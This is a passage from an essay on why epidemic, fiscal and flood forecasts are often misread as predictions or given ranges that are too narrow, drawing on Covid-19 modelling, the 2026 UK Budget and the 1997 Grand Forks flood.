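Some coverage exaggerated, such as City A.M.'s *Modellers exclude South Africa data indicating Omicron is milder than Delta variant*, which turned a complaint about one university's study into a claim about modellers in general. But the models that British advisers considered that month included severities as low as a tenth of Delta's. Medley and other members of SPI-M replied in a joint article that the worst case was only one of many possible futures the research groups had considered. Freedman, writing for the Institute for Government think tank in *New approach needed to avoid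 Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, called the row an unfortunate misunderstanding, "deliberate or not", and thought Medley's tweets had helped to cause it.

Nelson still asked a good question, and Medley did not answer it well. A minister deciding whether to impose restrictions needs to know about the scenarios in which they turn out to be unnecessary. If officials commission only the scenarios that would call for action, the published set will be skewed towards bad outcomes, and anyone who takes it as a rough picture of what might happen will be too pessimistic.

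Nelson and Andrews, in *Sage memo makes the case for lockdown*, reported at the time that the cabinet debated further restrictions and rejected them. England kept Plan B and did not lock down, so in the Omicron episode, unlike the earlier ones, the scenario's condition roughly held. Deaths still stayed below the bottom of the range. The inquiry's summary, reposted by a local blog in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), counts over 30,000 British deaths with Covid-19 from November 2021 to June 2022, or about 125 a day. That is an average, but daily deaths stayed below 600 even at their peak.

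Modellers often respond to a missed number by pointing out that it was only a scenario. That is a complete answer for the 510,000, because the conditions it assumed never occurred, but it doesn't work for the Omicron scenario. Government policy matched what that scenario assumed, and the projected outcome still did not occur. Omicron's lower severity, the faster booster programme and people's own caution may all have contributed.

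A year later Medley told Nelson, for The Spectator's *How did we get so close to lockdown last Christmas*, "We obviously made sure that the people we were talking to did understand." Hallett, however, found that ministers did not understand. Both could be true, since SPI-M-O mostly talked to officials, and ministers heard the results from somebody else.

### Readers' habits or modellers' reticence?

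Adam Kucharski, an epidemiologist who contributed about forty reports to SPI-M-O, thinks that people carry over a habit from weather forecasts, the model results that most of us see every day. Taking an umbrella doesn't change the weather, but people can change the course of an epidemic. In *Why do people assume all models are forecasts?*, he compares a scenario to the odds that a poker player works out before deciding whether to stay in a hand. If she folds because the odds are bad, she doesn't later treat the money she kept as evidence that the calculation was wrong.

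The comparison refutes the crudest criticism of Report 9. As an explanation of why people mistake scenarios for forecasts, it best fits the October slide, which showed the condition that newspapers ignored. It fits Report 9 less well. Readers who called the 510,000 a prediction did not need to get the idea from weather forecasts, because Report 9 itself used the verb "predict". The explanation does not fit Nelson at all, since he knew he was looking at scenarios and wanted to know how seriously to take them.

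Modellers also make forecasts, sometimes in the same interviews in which they discuss scenarios. In July 2021 Ferguson said it was "almost inevitable" that Britain would reach 100,000 cases a day once restrictions ended, and less than a month later he admitted that he had been "off". Kucharski recalls one clear forecast, that the Delta variant would make up most sequenced British cases by mid-May 2021. Even that forecast assumed that the variant was as transmissible as his group estimated and that the reopening would go ahead as planned. Audiences will find it hard to tell forecasts from scenarios when both come from the same people and both depend on conditions.

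Nguyen puts more of the responsibility on modellers. He argues that they handed over raw output, which strictly describes only simulated people, without explaining how far they believed it applied to real ones. Report 9's model had no care homes or essential workers, and the modellers knew their model better than any minister could. Nguyen's slogan is "tell me what you think (and why), not (just) what your models say". He wants modellers to attach a level of confidence to each result, and to widen or shift the range where they think the model is likely to be wrong.

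This is good advice, and Omicron is the best example of why. If the modellers had said that they had little confidence in the severity assumptions, or thought the top of the range improbable, they would have answered much of Nelson's complaint. But Nguyen is mainly concerned with readers who forget that the model is a simplification, while Hallett describes readers who forget the condition. Suppose the Imperial team had followed Nguyen's advice and widened their range to between 250,000 and 800,000 deaths, with medium confidence. That might have been a more honest estimate of deaths if nobody reacted, but a reader who forgot that condition would still have compared it with the actual death toll and declared it wrong.

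Neither explanation gives enough weight to how the government used the numbers. On 31 October it showed a frightening curve and then announced a lockdown. Viewers could reasonably infer that the government considered the curve plausible, because an implausible one would be a poor reason for closing the country. No title could fully prevent that inference. Andrew Morris, who chaired the Scottish government's Covid-19 advisory group, gave Hallett another reason when he said that governments often prefer "a single best prediction". Ministers who want a forecast and don't get one are likely to use the nearest scenario instead.

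### The climate pathway that became "business as usual"

Nguyen takes his remedy from climate science, which makes that field a useful test of it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used four pathways for future greenhouse gases in its fifth assessment report. The highest was RCP8.5, named after the extra energy, 8.5 watts per square metre, that the atmosphere would trap by 2100. Nguyen describes how the IPCC estimated the warming this pathway would cause. The panel took the range that contained 90% of the model runs, 2.6 to 4.8°C by the end of the century compared with 1986–2005. Because it judged that the models shared certain biases, it called this range only "likely", its term for a probability of at least 66%.

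The IPCC had done what Nguyen asks and reported its own judgment as well as its models' results. But the 66% was the probability of that much warming *given* those emissions. The IPCC attached no probability to the emissions themselves. Without one, many researchers and journalists called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which most readers will take to mean the future we should expect if nothing special is done.

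Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, two climate scientists, argued in *Nature* in 2020 that researchers should stop presenting RCP8.5, a high-emissions pathway, as the likely outcome. The pathway assumed roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which they considered increasingly implausible. It led to nearly 5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, while existing policies pointed to around 3°C. They still supported using it to study extreme risks.

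Donald Trump took up the complaint in May 2025, in an executive order on "gold standard science". The order cited federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of bad practice and described the pathway as a worst case built on highly unlikely assumptions. That description is fair enough, but it is weak evidence that the agencies' analyses were worthless, because a planner may have good reason to check whether a sea wall would survive an unlikely future. The scientists who design scenarios for the next international round of climate modelling have since judged emissions that high to be implausible and chosen a lower top pathway. One reason was that governments had adopted climate policies, so government action helped make RCP8.5 less likely, as it had with the projected 510,000 deaths.

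This history suggests that neither explanation is complete. Nguyen's remedy was in place for the warming estimates, and people still mistook the scenario for a forecast. Kucharski's weather habit doesn't explain why climate researchers, who know that emissions depend on human choices, used the misleading label themselves.

### Designing scenarios that are harder to misread

Some of the remedies are simple. The Office for Statistics Regulation wants governments to publish a model's outputs, methods and main assumptions when they quote it. Hallett recommends that governments prepare a short training module on modelling in advance and deliver it to ministers, officials and their communications staff at the start of an emergency. The training might help, but nobody has tested it, and SPI-M-O's explanatory documents had much the same purpose.

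Presenting scenarios in pairs that make the same assumptions about the virus and differ only in policy looks more promising. All the curves on the October slide assumed no change in policy, so viewers saw the danger but not the lockdown's expected effect. Showing a second set of curves beside the first makes it much harder to take either as *the* forecast, because they cannot both happen.

Pairs do not answer Nelson's question about likelihood, and modellers have a serious objection to answering it. Any likelihood for 4,000 deaths a day would include a guess about what the ministers themselves will decide, and Kucharski points out that this can become circular. If a modeller assumes that people "surely won't let it get out of hand", the model will never show a bad outcome, and a minister may conclude that there is no need to act.

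The objection is right about policy, but it doesn't rule out stating likelihoods for everything else. Omicron's severity was a fact about the virus that no minister could change. Modellers could have given a probability for it and left the policy open. With invented numbers for peak deaths a day, the result might look like this:

| | Probability | No new measures | New measures | Deaths prevented |
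|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe variant | 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Mild variant | 80% | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Weighted average | | 640 | 280 | 360 |

The table does not assign a probability to ministers acting. It lets them compare the two policies and see that the case for new measures depends heavily on a one-in-five chance that the variant is severe. If modellers had shown them only the first row, because it was the one that called for a decision, the measures would have appeared to prevent 1,200 deaths a day instead of an expected 360. Ministers who see all the rows might still choose the measures as insurance against the severe case, but they would know that this was their reason.

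A rough judgement of severity would have been better than none, even if modellers had too little data in early December 2021 to quantify it. SAGE was already making such judgements about other things. The minutes of the *Ninety-eighth SAGE meeting on COVID-19* (2021), held on 7 December, state with "high confidence" that hospital admissions from Omicron would soon follow the rise in infections. Whitty told Hallett that the group should have rated its confidence this way from the beginning. Nguyen notes that this takes no extra data or computing power, only experts who are willing to record their judgement.

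The public's behaviour is the hardest part to fit into such a table. Ministers do not choose it, so in principle modellers should give it a probability, as they would for the severity of the variant. But people respond to rising deaths, to government announcements and perhaps to the scenarios themselves. Ferguson told the inquiry that very few models try to predict these changes, because nobody has a good quantitative understanding of them. Medley likewise attributes most of the models' inability to predict numbers accurately to unpredictable behaviour. A modeller can add a row in which people stay at home without being told to, but its probability will be little better than a guess.

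## How overconfident have models and experts been?

A modeller who can't predict how people will behave can still make an honest forecast by giving a range wide enough to allow for that uncertainty. During the pandemic, most ranges were too narrow. The evidence is unusually good, because two American evaluations alone compared more than ten million forecasts with what happened. They tested the ranges as modellers issued them, before officials or journalists could drop them.

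### Measuring overconfidence

Suppose a modeller issues twenty 95% prediction intervals and eight of the outcomes fall outside them. Her coverage is 60%, and she should have expected about one miss. If the forecasts were independent, a well-calibrated modeller would miss eight or more only about three times in a million, so bad luck is an implausible explanation. If her errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, her intervals needed to be about 2.3 times as wide to achieve 95% coverage.

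Epidemic forecasts are rarely independent. Twenty weekly forecasts of the same winter wave can all miss because of one wrong assumption, which is closer to one mistake than to twenty. A fair test of overconfidence needs forecasts from many places and several waves.

It also needs a penalty for vague ranges, so evaluators use a score that charges for both width and misses. For a single 95% interval it is

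score = width of the interval + 40 × (distance by which the outcome missed it)

and lower is better. Say one forecaster gives 480 to 520 deaths and another gives 350 to 650. If 510 people die, the first scores 40 and the second 300, so precision pays. If 560 die, the first scores 40 + 40 × 40 = 1,640 and the second still scores 300. The weighted interval score, which the large American evaluations used, combines scores of this kind for a whole set of intervals from narrow to wide.

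### Why epidemic errors grow

If an outbreak starts at 1,000 new infections a day and that number doubles every three days, it reaches about 1,024,000 a day after 30 days. If it doubles every four days, it reaches about 181,000. Early in an epidemic, a modeller may be unable to tell which doubling time is right, even though the first leads to a 30-day forecast nearly six times as high as the second.

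The ratio between the two paths doubles every 12 days. It is 2 after 12 days and 4 after 24, and would reach 32 by day 60 if nothing slowed the spread. But people react and fewer remain susceptible, so the early growth rate never lasts long. A modeller then has to predict when growth will slow, which is no easier.

The errors are also lopsided. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time midway between the two, at three and a half days, will forecast about 380,000 infections a day. That is about 200,000 too high if the slower path is right and about 640,000 too low if the faster one is. An interval that extends equally far above and below the central estimate will therefore tend to leave out the worst outcomes.

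### The IHME model and the White House

On 29 March 2020 Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus task force coordinator, cited a new model from the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). Two days later the White House projected 100,000 to 240,000 American deaths with social distancing, and Birx gave a figure of 1 to 2 million without mitigation, according to Axios' *White House projects 100,000 to 240,000 U.S. coronavirus deaths* (2020). The administration used IHME's projections to develop its national guidelines, and by mid-April the projections were reportedly influencing its reopening plans, according to KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*.

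The early IHME model used the curves of daily deaths from places where the epidemic was further along, such as Wuhan and cities in Italy and Spain, to estimate where each American state was on a similar curve. It did not represent how the virus spreads. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, objected that the model assumed social distancing had the same effect everywhere. China had imposed its restrictions after only 17 deaths and enforced them more strictly than other countries did. The method also could not predict a second wave.

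In late March 2020, IHME projected 81,114 American deaths from Covid-19 over four months, with a wide 95% range of 38,242 to 162,106. Jewell and colleagues argued that IHME's ranges should have been even wider, because they did not account for errors in the death counts or in the form of the model. Between 27 and 30 March, IHME's projection for New York rose from 10,243 deaths to 15,546, but the top of its range fell from 26,444 to 22,255.

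Theo Vos of IHME replied to such complaints that the changes were well within the stated bounds. He had a point about the long-range totals, since New York's new figure lay inside the old range. The short-range forecasts were much worse. A team led by Sally Cripps, a statistician at the University of Sydney, found that the 95% intervals contained the next day's deaths only 30% of the time. By the same bell-curve arithmetic as before, the intervals needed to be about five times as wide.

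Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, defends the model on other grounds. IHME headed its web page "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020", and much of the country never had restrictions that strict. So the 107,000 deaths by the end of May do not refute a projection of about 60,000. On this view, the White House misused the model by citing it to support a short extension of much looser measures. Schroeder, who has worked with IHME's director, concedes that the director said, "We were willing to make a forecast."

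This is a reasonable defence of the 60,000, but not of the next-day intervals. People who die of Covid-19 tomorrow mostly caught it weeks ago, so what a governor does today can hardly change tomorrow's count. Erratic reporting is a better excuse, because a state might record a weekend's deaths on a Monday. But IHME was forecasting from reported deaths, so its intervals should have allowed for the way states report them.

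Models other than IHME's also had difficulty. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) compared four models' forecasts of daily deaths in New York State from 25 March to 5 June. Only 10.2% of the predictions came within 10% of the recorded figure. This measures accuracy rather than overconfidence, since a forecast that is 30% off need not be overconfident if it came with a wide enough range.

### What the Forecast Hub found

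The best evidence comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a University of Massachusetts laboratory set up in April 2020. It is separate from the Scenario Modeling Hub. Teams submitted forecasts every week, before the outcomes were known, so they could not leave out the bad ones afterwards.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly reported deaths one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks to October 2021. They compared the models with a simple baseline that used last week's deaths as its central forecast and based its range on the size of past weekly changes.

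| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Error relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 90% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 0.63 |
| Baseline | 88% | 1.00 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 87% | 3.17 |
| IHME-SEIR | 59% | 0.79 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 1.37 |

The ensemble, which combined all the eligible models, had 39% less error than the baseline, as measured by the weighted interval score. It was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. For half of the 28 models, the 95% intervals covered the actual outcome less than 80% of the time, so they missed more than four times as often as they should have. The simple baseline had better coverage than 24 of the other 27 models.

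The table also shows why coverage and accuracy need separate measures. IHME's later model, which did represent transmission, had less error than the baseline even though its intervals missed the actual outcome 41% of the time. A policymaker could have learned something from its central forecasts but should not have trusted its ranges. By contrast, epiforecasts-ensemble1 had fairly good coverage, but its total error was more than three times the baseline's.

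Average coverage makes forecasts look more reliable than they are during waves, because in many weeks an epidemic does roughly what it did the week before. Cramer and colleagues found that forecasts were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, even the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time.

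Forecasts of cases were worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million of them. The share of reported counts that fell within the 95% intervals dropped below 50% as cases climbed in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, reported cases in most locations fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon from one to four weeks.

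Deaths are probably easier to forecast than cases because they follow cases by some weeks, so modellers can use current case counts to predict them. Cases come much sooner after infection and give less warning, which is also why forecasts of them are valuable. A hospital manager has little use for a forecast that works well in quiet weeks and fails when admissions take off.

*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* broadly agrees with Lopez and colleagues about the individual models, finding that around two-thirds of those for cases did no better than a forecast of no change. But it found no advantage for ensembles, whereas Lopez and colleagues found that ensembles did best. The scoring may explain some of this difference, because *Accuracy* used percentage error, which measures only the error of the central estimate and so doesn't reward an ensemble for a range that better reflects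 the uncertainty.

There is much less evidence for more recent seasons. A presentation in the Center for Outbreak Response Innovation's *CORI Community of Practice Summer Series (Part 2)* (2026) reports that influenza forecasts have been improving relative to a baseline, while Covid-19 forecasts have become worse since the 2024–25 season. It gives no figures, but the decline for Covid-19 suggests that more years of practice with a disease may not steadily improve forecasts of it.

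### Experts without models

Ministers and journalists also ask experts for their own estimates. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). Each person answered four questions about the state of the pandemic at the end of the year, giving for each a best estimate and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

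| Question | Median expert | Outcome | Experts' ranges that contained it | Public's ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 4.55 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

A well-calibrated person would have been right on about three of the four questions, but the experts averaged 1.8. They still did far better than the public, including the quarter who scored highest on a numeracy test. They put the worldwide fatality rate at more than twice the later estimate, so optimism alone doesn't explain their errors.

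The survey is weaker evidence than the number of respondents suggests. All 140 experts forecast the same epidemic, so one surprise, such as a large autumn wave, could make most of them wrong at once. Three of the four outcomes also depend on the same team's estimates of how deadly the virus was. The researchers recruited the experts through social media. Only 19 were epidemiologists, and few if any may have been advising the government. The results are a good guide to how much to trust a scientist's off-the-cuff number on the evening news, but they are less useful for judging SAGE.

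Expert forecasts of epidemics can be too high as well as too low. Recchia and colleagues cite research showing that only 37% of published forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Seven of the forecasts were meant as best cases, and four of those exceeded the final toll.

Human judgement can nevertheless compete with models. Between October 2020 and March 2021, researchers collected weekly forecasts from volunteers, many of them infectious disease modellers, and compared them with the combined model forecasts from the German and Polish Forecast Hub. Two weeks ahead, the volunteers' combined forecast had 11% less error than the models' for cases, but 26% more for deaths. The volunteers were overconfident too, and neither their forecasts nor the models' predicted when German cases would peak in November. But the volunteers adjusted fastest once the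 trend turned, possibly because they had read about the new restrictions in the news. The experiment was small, with the typical forecast combining only about six people's answers, and the only two participants who took part every week were running the study.

Inexperience with Covid-19 cannot fully explain forecasters' overconfidence, because economists who forecast the same things every quarter and soon learn how they did are overconfident too. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore examined the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that its members were right much less often than their stated confidence implied.

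### The University of Illinois reopening

In the summer of 2020, two physicists at the University of Illinois, Nigel Goldenfeld and Sergei Maslov, led the modelling for their university's plan to bring students back. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic*, their model covered how students mixed when they studied, ate and went to parties, and even how many virus particles a person gives off when shouting over music in a bar. The team allowed for wide uncertainty about these factors. The results suggested that in-person teaching could resume without exponential spread if the university tested every student twice a week, required masks and traced contacts.

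By 3 September, a week into the semester, nearly 800 students had tested positive, more than the model had projected for the whole period up to Thanksgiving. The university suspended nonessential activities. Goldenfeld said the team had not expected some students to go to parties after testing positive and being told to quarantine.

Some invented numbers show why their generous ranges did not help. Suppose an infected student who remains at large infects three others, and testing finds 80% of infected students, who then isolate and infect nobody. The average is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 new infections per case, and the outbreak shrinks. A careful modeller might worry that testing finds only 70%, or hope for 90%, and report a range of 0.3 to 0.9. The whole range is below 1, so the plan looks safe. Now suppose a quarter of the students who should isolate carry on as before. The average becomes

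3 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 1.2,

and the outbreak grows. The modeller tested the uncertainty that she had thought of, and the result still fell outside her range because every run assumed that students would obey.

Goldenfeld says the model was meant to find out whether a set of measures *could* work, not to predict the number of cases on a given date. This resembles the usual defence of a scenario, but it is weaker here because the Illinois modellers had not noticed they were assuming that students would obey quarantine. They therefore could not have stated that condition, as was done on the British slide of October 2020.

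### Has forecasting failed?

John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner drew the sweeping conclusion from the early record that forecasting for Covid-19 "has failed". Their reasons include poor data, wrong assumptions, estimates that swing widely when an input changes, and "group-think and bandwagon effects". *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance*, a paper on ambulance services, quotes their list at length.

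Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo replied that a poor record of single-number forecasts is irrelevant. The size of a pandemic is fat-tailed, meaning that rare, enormous events account for much of the average harm. If 99 outbreaks in 100 kill 1,000 people and the hundredth kills 10 million, a forecaster who always predicts 1,000 will be right 99% of the time. Yet the average toll is about 101,000, almost all of it from the outbreak the forecaster missed. They argued that governments should prepare for the extremes, and that the inability to forecast is a reason for more caution.

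Taleb and his co-authors are right that a single number is the wrong forecast for this kind of risk, and that a forecaster can be right most of the time and still leave out something disastrous. However, their argument is most useful at the start of a pandemic. A hospital manager in the middle of one still has to decide how many nurses to roster in two weeks' time, and a decent forecast with a range that reflects its uncertainty is useful for that.

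Later evidence also makes "has failed" too strong a verdict on COVID-19 forecasting as a whole. The Forecast Hub's ensemble clearly improved on the baseline for deaths up to four weeks ahead, and on average its prediction intervals contained the actual number of deaths about as often as they should have. The verdict does fit case forecasts in the weeks when a new wave was beginning to grow rapidly, and the early IHME model's next-day intervals.

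### Why the ranges are too narrow

The most important cause of overconfidence is structural uncertainty, or uncertainty about whether the model has the right form, as the Illinois case illustrates. Running a model more times does not reduce this uncertainty, because every run uses the same form.

Errors in the data matter when they change over time. If a state always records half of its Covid-19 deaths, a forecast of recorded deaths may still be good. Jewell and colleagues point out that early death counts suffered from reporting delays and a lack of tests, which make an epidemic's growth look slower than it is. Every team that fits its model to those counts will inherit the error, and the agreement between their models will look like evidence that the forecasts are right.

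Shared assumptions have a similar effect. Only seven of the 28 models in the Forecast Hub evaluation explicitly assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period. That may be one reason so many forecasts were too low on the way up and too high on the way down. Averaging models cancels out errors only when they point in different directions. If three models forecast 400, 450 and 500 deaths and 700 people die, any average of the three will be at least 200 too low.

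Audiences tend to reward precision. Jewell and colleagues called IHME's appearance of certainty "seductive when the world is desperate to know what lies ahead". IHME published forecasts for every state through the end of the epidemic, when more cautious modellers did not. Even a good scoring system can't entirely remove this temptation. Cramer and colleagues found that some overconfident models were often among the best for a given place and week, and often among the worst. The ensemble was the most reliable model overall but ranked first less often than any other. An official who chooses the model that was most accurate last week may well choose an overconfident one.

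The baseline's coverage was good because its range came from how much the death counts had actually moved from week to week, whatever the cause. A modeller could partly correct overconfidence in the same way, by setting the width of an interval from the size of her own past errors, which already include the effects of bad data and wrong assumptions. This works only as long as future changes are no more unusual than past ones. When Omicron arrived, infections grew faster than in earlier waves, and a range built from past errors would probably have been too narrow.

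## How does a range become a single number?

A modeller can issue an honest range that never reaches the person who decides. The range is usually lost unintentionally, because each person who summarises the result keeps what the next reader seems to need, and the middle of the range is short and looks like an answer. The British Budget of 28 October 2026 is a useful example because the full forecast, its summary and the politicians' remarks all appeared within a day or so.

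### From 56% to "met"

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is the independent body that forecasts Britain's public finances. By law it must assess whether the government is likely to meet its main fiscal rule. The rule currently requires a surplus in 2029–30 on the current budget, which excludes investment. For that year, the central forecast in the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) is a surplus of £15 billion, with a 56% chance of any surplus at all.

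On the front page of its website, the OBR (2026) wrote that the government met the rule "with a reduced margin which is small relative to risks around the forecast". This is a fair warning, but it omits the 56%. John Healey, the chancellor, told Parliament that his headroom, as politicians call the margin, would fall to £15 billion. He had used part of it to absorb the cost of the Iran war, and "that is what a buffer is for", according to The Business Times' *UK finance minister vows to keep fiscal position stable through economic storms* (2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, then told broadcasters that "the fiscal rules are met", quoted in LBC's *‘Budget is bold enough’ despite limited ‘room for manoeuvre’, Andy Burnham says*.

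In the Budget case, nobody misreported the central forecast, and the chancellor had the probability because the OBR had sent him a near-final draft six days earlier. During the pandemic, by contrast, ministers often saw only somebody else's summary.

The £15 billion margin is small compared with past forecast errors. Since 2010, the median gap between the OBR's forecasts and the outcome three years later has been £34 billion. The gap is large because a budget balance is the difference between two much larger totals, revenue and spending. By the end of the forecast period, the government will be raising and spending over £1.5 trillion a year, so a 1% error in revenue would be about as big as the margin.

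One way to estimate the chance of meeting the rule is to start from the median miss of £34 billion. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the forecast, a median miss of that size implies a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about £50 billion. The chance of a surplus is then about 62%. The OBR's figure is lower because its range is twice as wide, with a 60% chance that the outcome will lie between a deficit of about £70 billion and a surplus of about £100 billion. One likely reason for the difference is that the size of the worst misses doesn't affect the median, and the pandemic and the energy shocks caused some very large ones. Both calculations put the chance of missing the rule at more than a third, so describing it as "met" overstates how certain the outcome is.

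The pass-or-fail verdict also exaggerates small changes. The OBR estimates that a chancellor would need a margin of about £25 billion for a 60% chance of meeting the rule, and about £50 billion for a 70% chance. Near the present margin, an extra £1 billion adds only about 0.4 percentage points to that chance. A chancellor forecast to meet the rule by £1 billion therefore has almost the same chance of success as one forecast to miss it by £1 billion, but only the second is reported to have broken his own rule.

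Chancellors have good reason to aim for the right side of that line, and they can do so precisely. Healey received the final forecast without his new measures on 18 September, a month before his last decisions were due. That forecast showed a margin of £12.5 billion, which his measures raised to £14.5 billion.

About £4 billion of this depends on a promise to raise fuel duty, the tax on petrol and diesel, from July 2027. The same Budget had postponed the rise to that date. The OBR counts the money because it judges the rule under the government's stated policy. Helen Miller, the director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, raised a similar worry about spending, telling LBC and other outlets that history should make people sceptical of tight plans for later years. The central forecast is therefore partly a scenario, since it assumes ministers will do what they say. The 56% is based on the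 same assumption, so it doesn't allow for the chance that they will change their minds.

Healey's margin is about half the average that chancellors have left since 2010. The practice has improved in one respect, though, because the rule now applies to the third year of the forecast. Earlier rules often applied to the fourth or fifth, which left more time for things to go wrong. The shorter horizon is partly why the chance of meeting the rule fell only from 59% to 56% after November 2025, although the margin shrank by a third.

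### Why both sides leave the range out

Ministers have to set one rate of income tax, and engineers have to build a dike to one height. It is hard to write a Budget around "somewhere between a £70 billion deficit and a £100 billion surplus". In Britain the law even requires a single figure, or as the OBR puts it, "a precise forecast for a set of very uncertain outcomes".

Modellers can lose their audience to someone who offers more definite forecasts, as happened in the spring of 2020 when the White House used IHME's.

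Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania, who has studied forecasters for decades, describes an incentive that seems to work the other way. At a conference in June covered by the Harvard Kennedy School (2026), he said that high-status forecasters have little reason to give explicit numbers, because "the best they can do is tie". They prefer phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Forecasters can be tested for overconfidence only if they state a probability or an interval. A vague phrase is never clearly wrong, and although a single number is nearly always slightly wrong, the error doesn't show overconfidence if the forecaster never said how far off the number might be.

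Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, calls the result "incredible certitude", meaning exact claims that the underlying analysis cannot support. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) divides it into six types. *Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2025) gives examples of three of them, from official statistics, criminal justice and medicine. The other three examples in the table are not Manski's.

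| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | A figure that people generally accept as true, though it may not be | Official American economic statistics, published as if exact |
| Dueling certitudes | Contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions | Rival findings in research on criminal justice |
| Wishful extrapolation | Extending a result by means of untenable assumptions | Applying medical research to patients unlike those in the study |
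| Conflating science and advocacy | Choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion | A ministry that wants a tax cut assumes the cut will pay for itself |
| Illogical certitude | An unfounded conclusion that comes from an error in logic | Treating Britain's actual Covid-19 deaths as proof that the figure of 510,000 was a failed prediction |
| Media overreach | Premature or exaggerated reporting | Turning a complaint about one university's Omicron study into a claim about modellers in general |

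The chancellor's headroom is best classed as conventional certitude. Ministers, opponents and journalists all argue as if the £15 billion were a known amount. The OBR publishes the range and describes it as just as important as the central forecast, so it is not to blame for this.

Economists often excuse false precision by pointing to incentives like these. Manski (2020), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, examined such excuses and concluded that they have appeal "at most" in a few limited contexts. His main worry, in a passage quoted by Curry (2018) in *The lure of incredible certitude*, a post on a climate scientist's blog, is that people who think the existing predictions are accurate will see no value in new research. They will also overlook strategies that help a society cope with uncertainty, such as diversifying or gathering more information before committing. For example, a chancellor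 who thinks his £15 billion is solid has no reason to keep a tax rise in reserve.

### Grand Forks, 1997

For weeks before the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, in April 1997, the US National Weather Service predicted a peak of 49 feet. The river reached 54 feet, and the flood forced 50,000 people in Grand Forks and neighbouring East Grand Forks to leave their homes, according to MPR News' *Flood forecasting improves after 1997 disaster* (2007). Some residents blamed the Weather Service for the inaccurate warning.

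According to the US National Academies, the forecasters raised their crest forecast as the flood developed, from 50 feet on 14 April to 52 feet on 17 April and 54 feet on 18 April. None of these forecasts came with a numerical measure of uncertainty. The forecasters described uncertainty and severity in general terms, and at a headquarters press conference the Weather Service spoke of "more water than you've ever seen before". That phrase could mean almost any height, so people in Grand Forks still couldn't tell how far off the forecasts might be.

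Hoss (2013), in *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management*, analysed past American floods and found that the Weather Service's daily forecasts, which cover up to four days ahead, can miss by several feet. They also tend to be too low, especially when made further ahead. These findings cover American rivers in general, but the Grand Forks revisions look similar, with the forecast rising four feet in four days. An outlook issued weeks ahead would presumably be less accurate.

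Suppose a town hears a forecast that the river will reach 49 feet and builds its dikes to hold 52. (The dike height and the errors below are invented to show the arithmetic.) If past forecast errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the river will top the dikes depends on how spread out those errors are.

| Standard deviation of past errors | Chance of topping the dikes | Chance if forecasts also run a foot low on average |
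|---|---|---|
| 2 feet | 7% | 16% |
| 4 feet | 23% | 31% |
| 6 feet | 31% | 37% |

If forecast errors have a standard deviation of four feet, the town has nearly a one-in-four chance of flooding even with three feet to spare, or nearly one in three if the forecasts tend to run low. People who knew that might buy insurance, move patients out of the hospital or keep adding sandbags. To cut the risk to 5% with unbiased forecasts, the town would have to build to about 55.6 feet, which is 6.6 feet above the forecast of 49.

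*Caveant admonitus ("Let the forewarned beware")*, a review of the whole warning system, lists the handling of forecast uncertainty among the system's failings. *Who decides?* (Pielke 1999) addresses the question of responsibility. Forecasters know their own record, so it is reasonable to expect them to publish it. But they do not know what a flooded hospital would cost the town, or how much its taxpayers would pay for another three feet of dike. If forecasters pass on only the middle of the range, the town chooses a level of risk without realizing it.

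### Scenarios instead of fan charts

The Bank of England is known for its fan charts, which show the central path of a variable such as inflation, surrounded by bands that widen and fade as they move into the future. In the Office for Budget Responsibility's version, each pair of bands adds 20% of the probability, and the last 20% lies outside the fan. A reader can see at once that the central line is only one of many possible paths.

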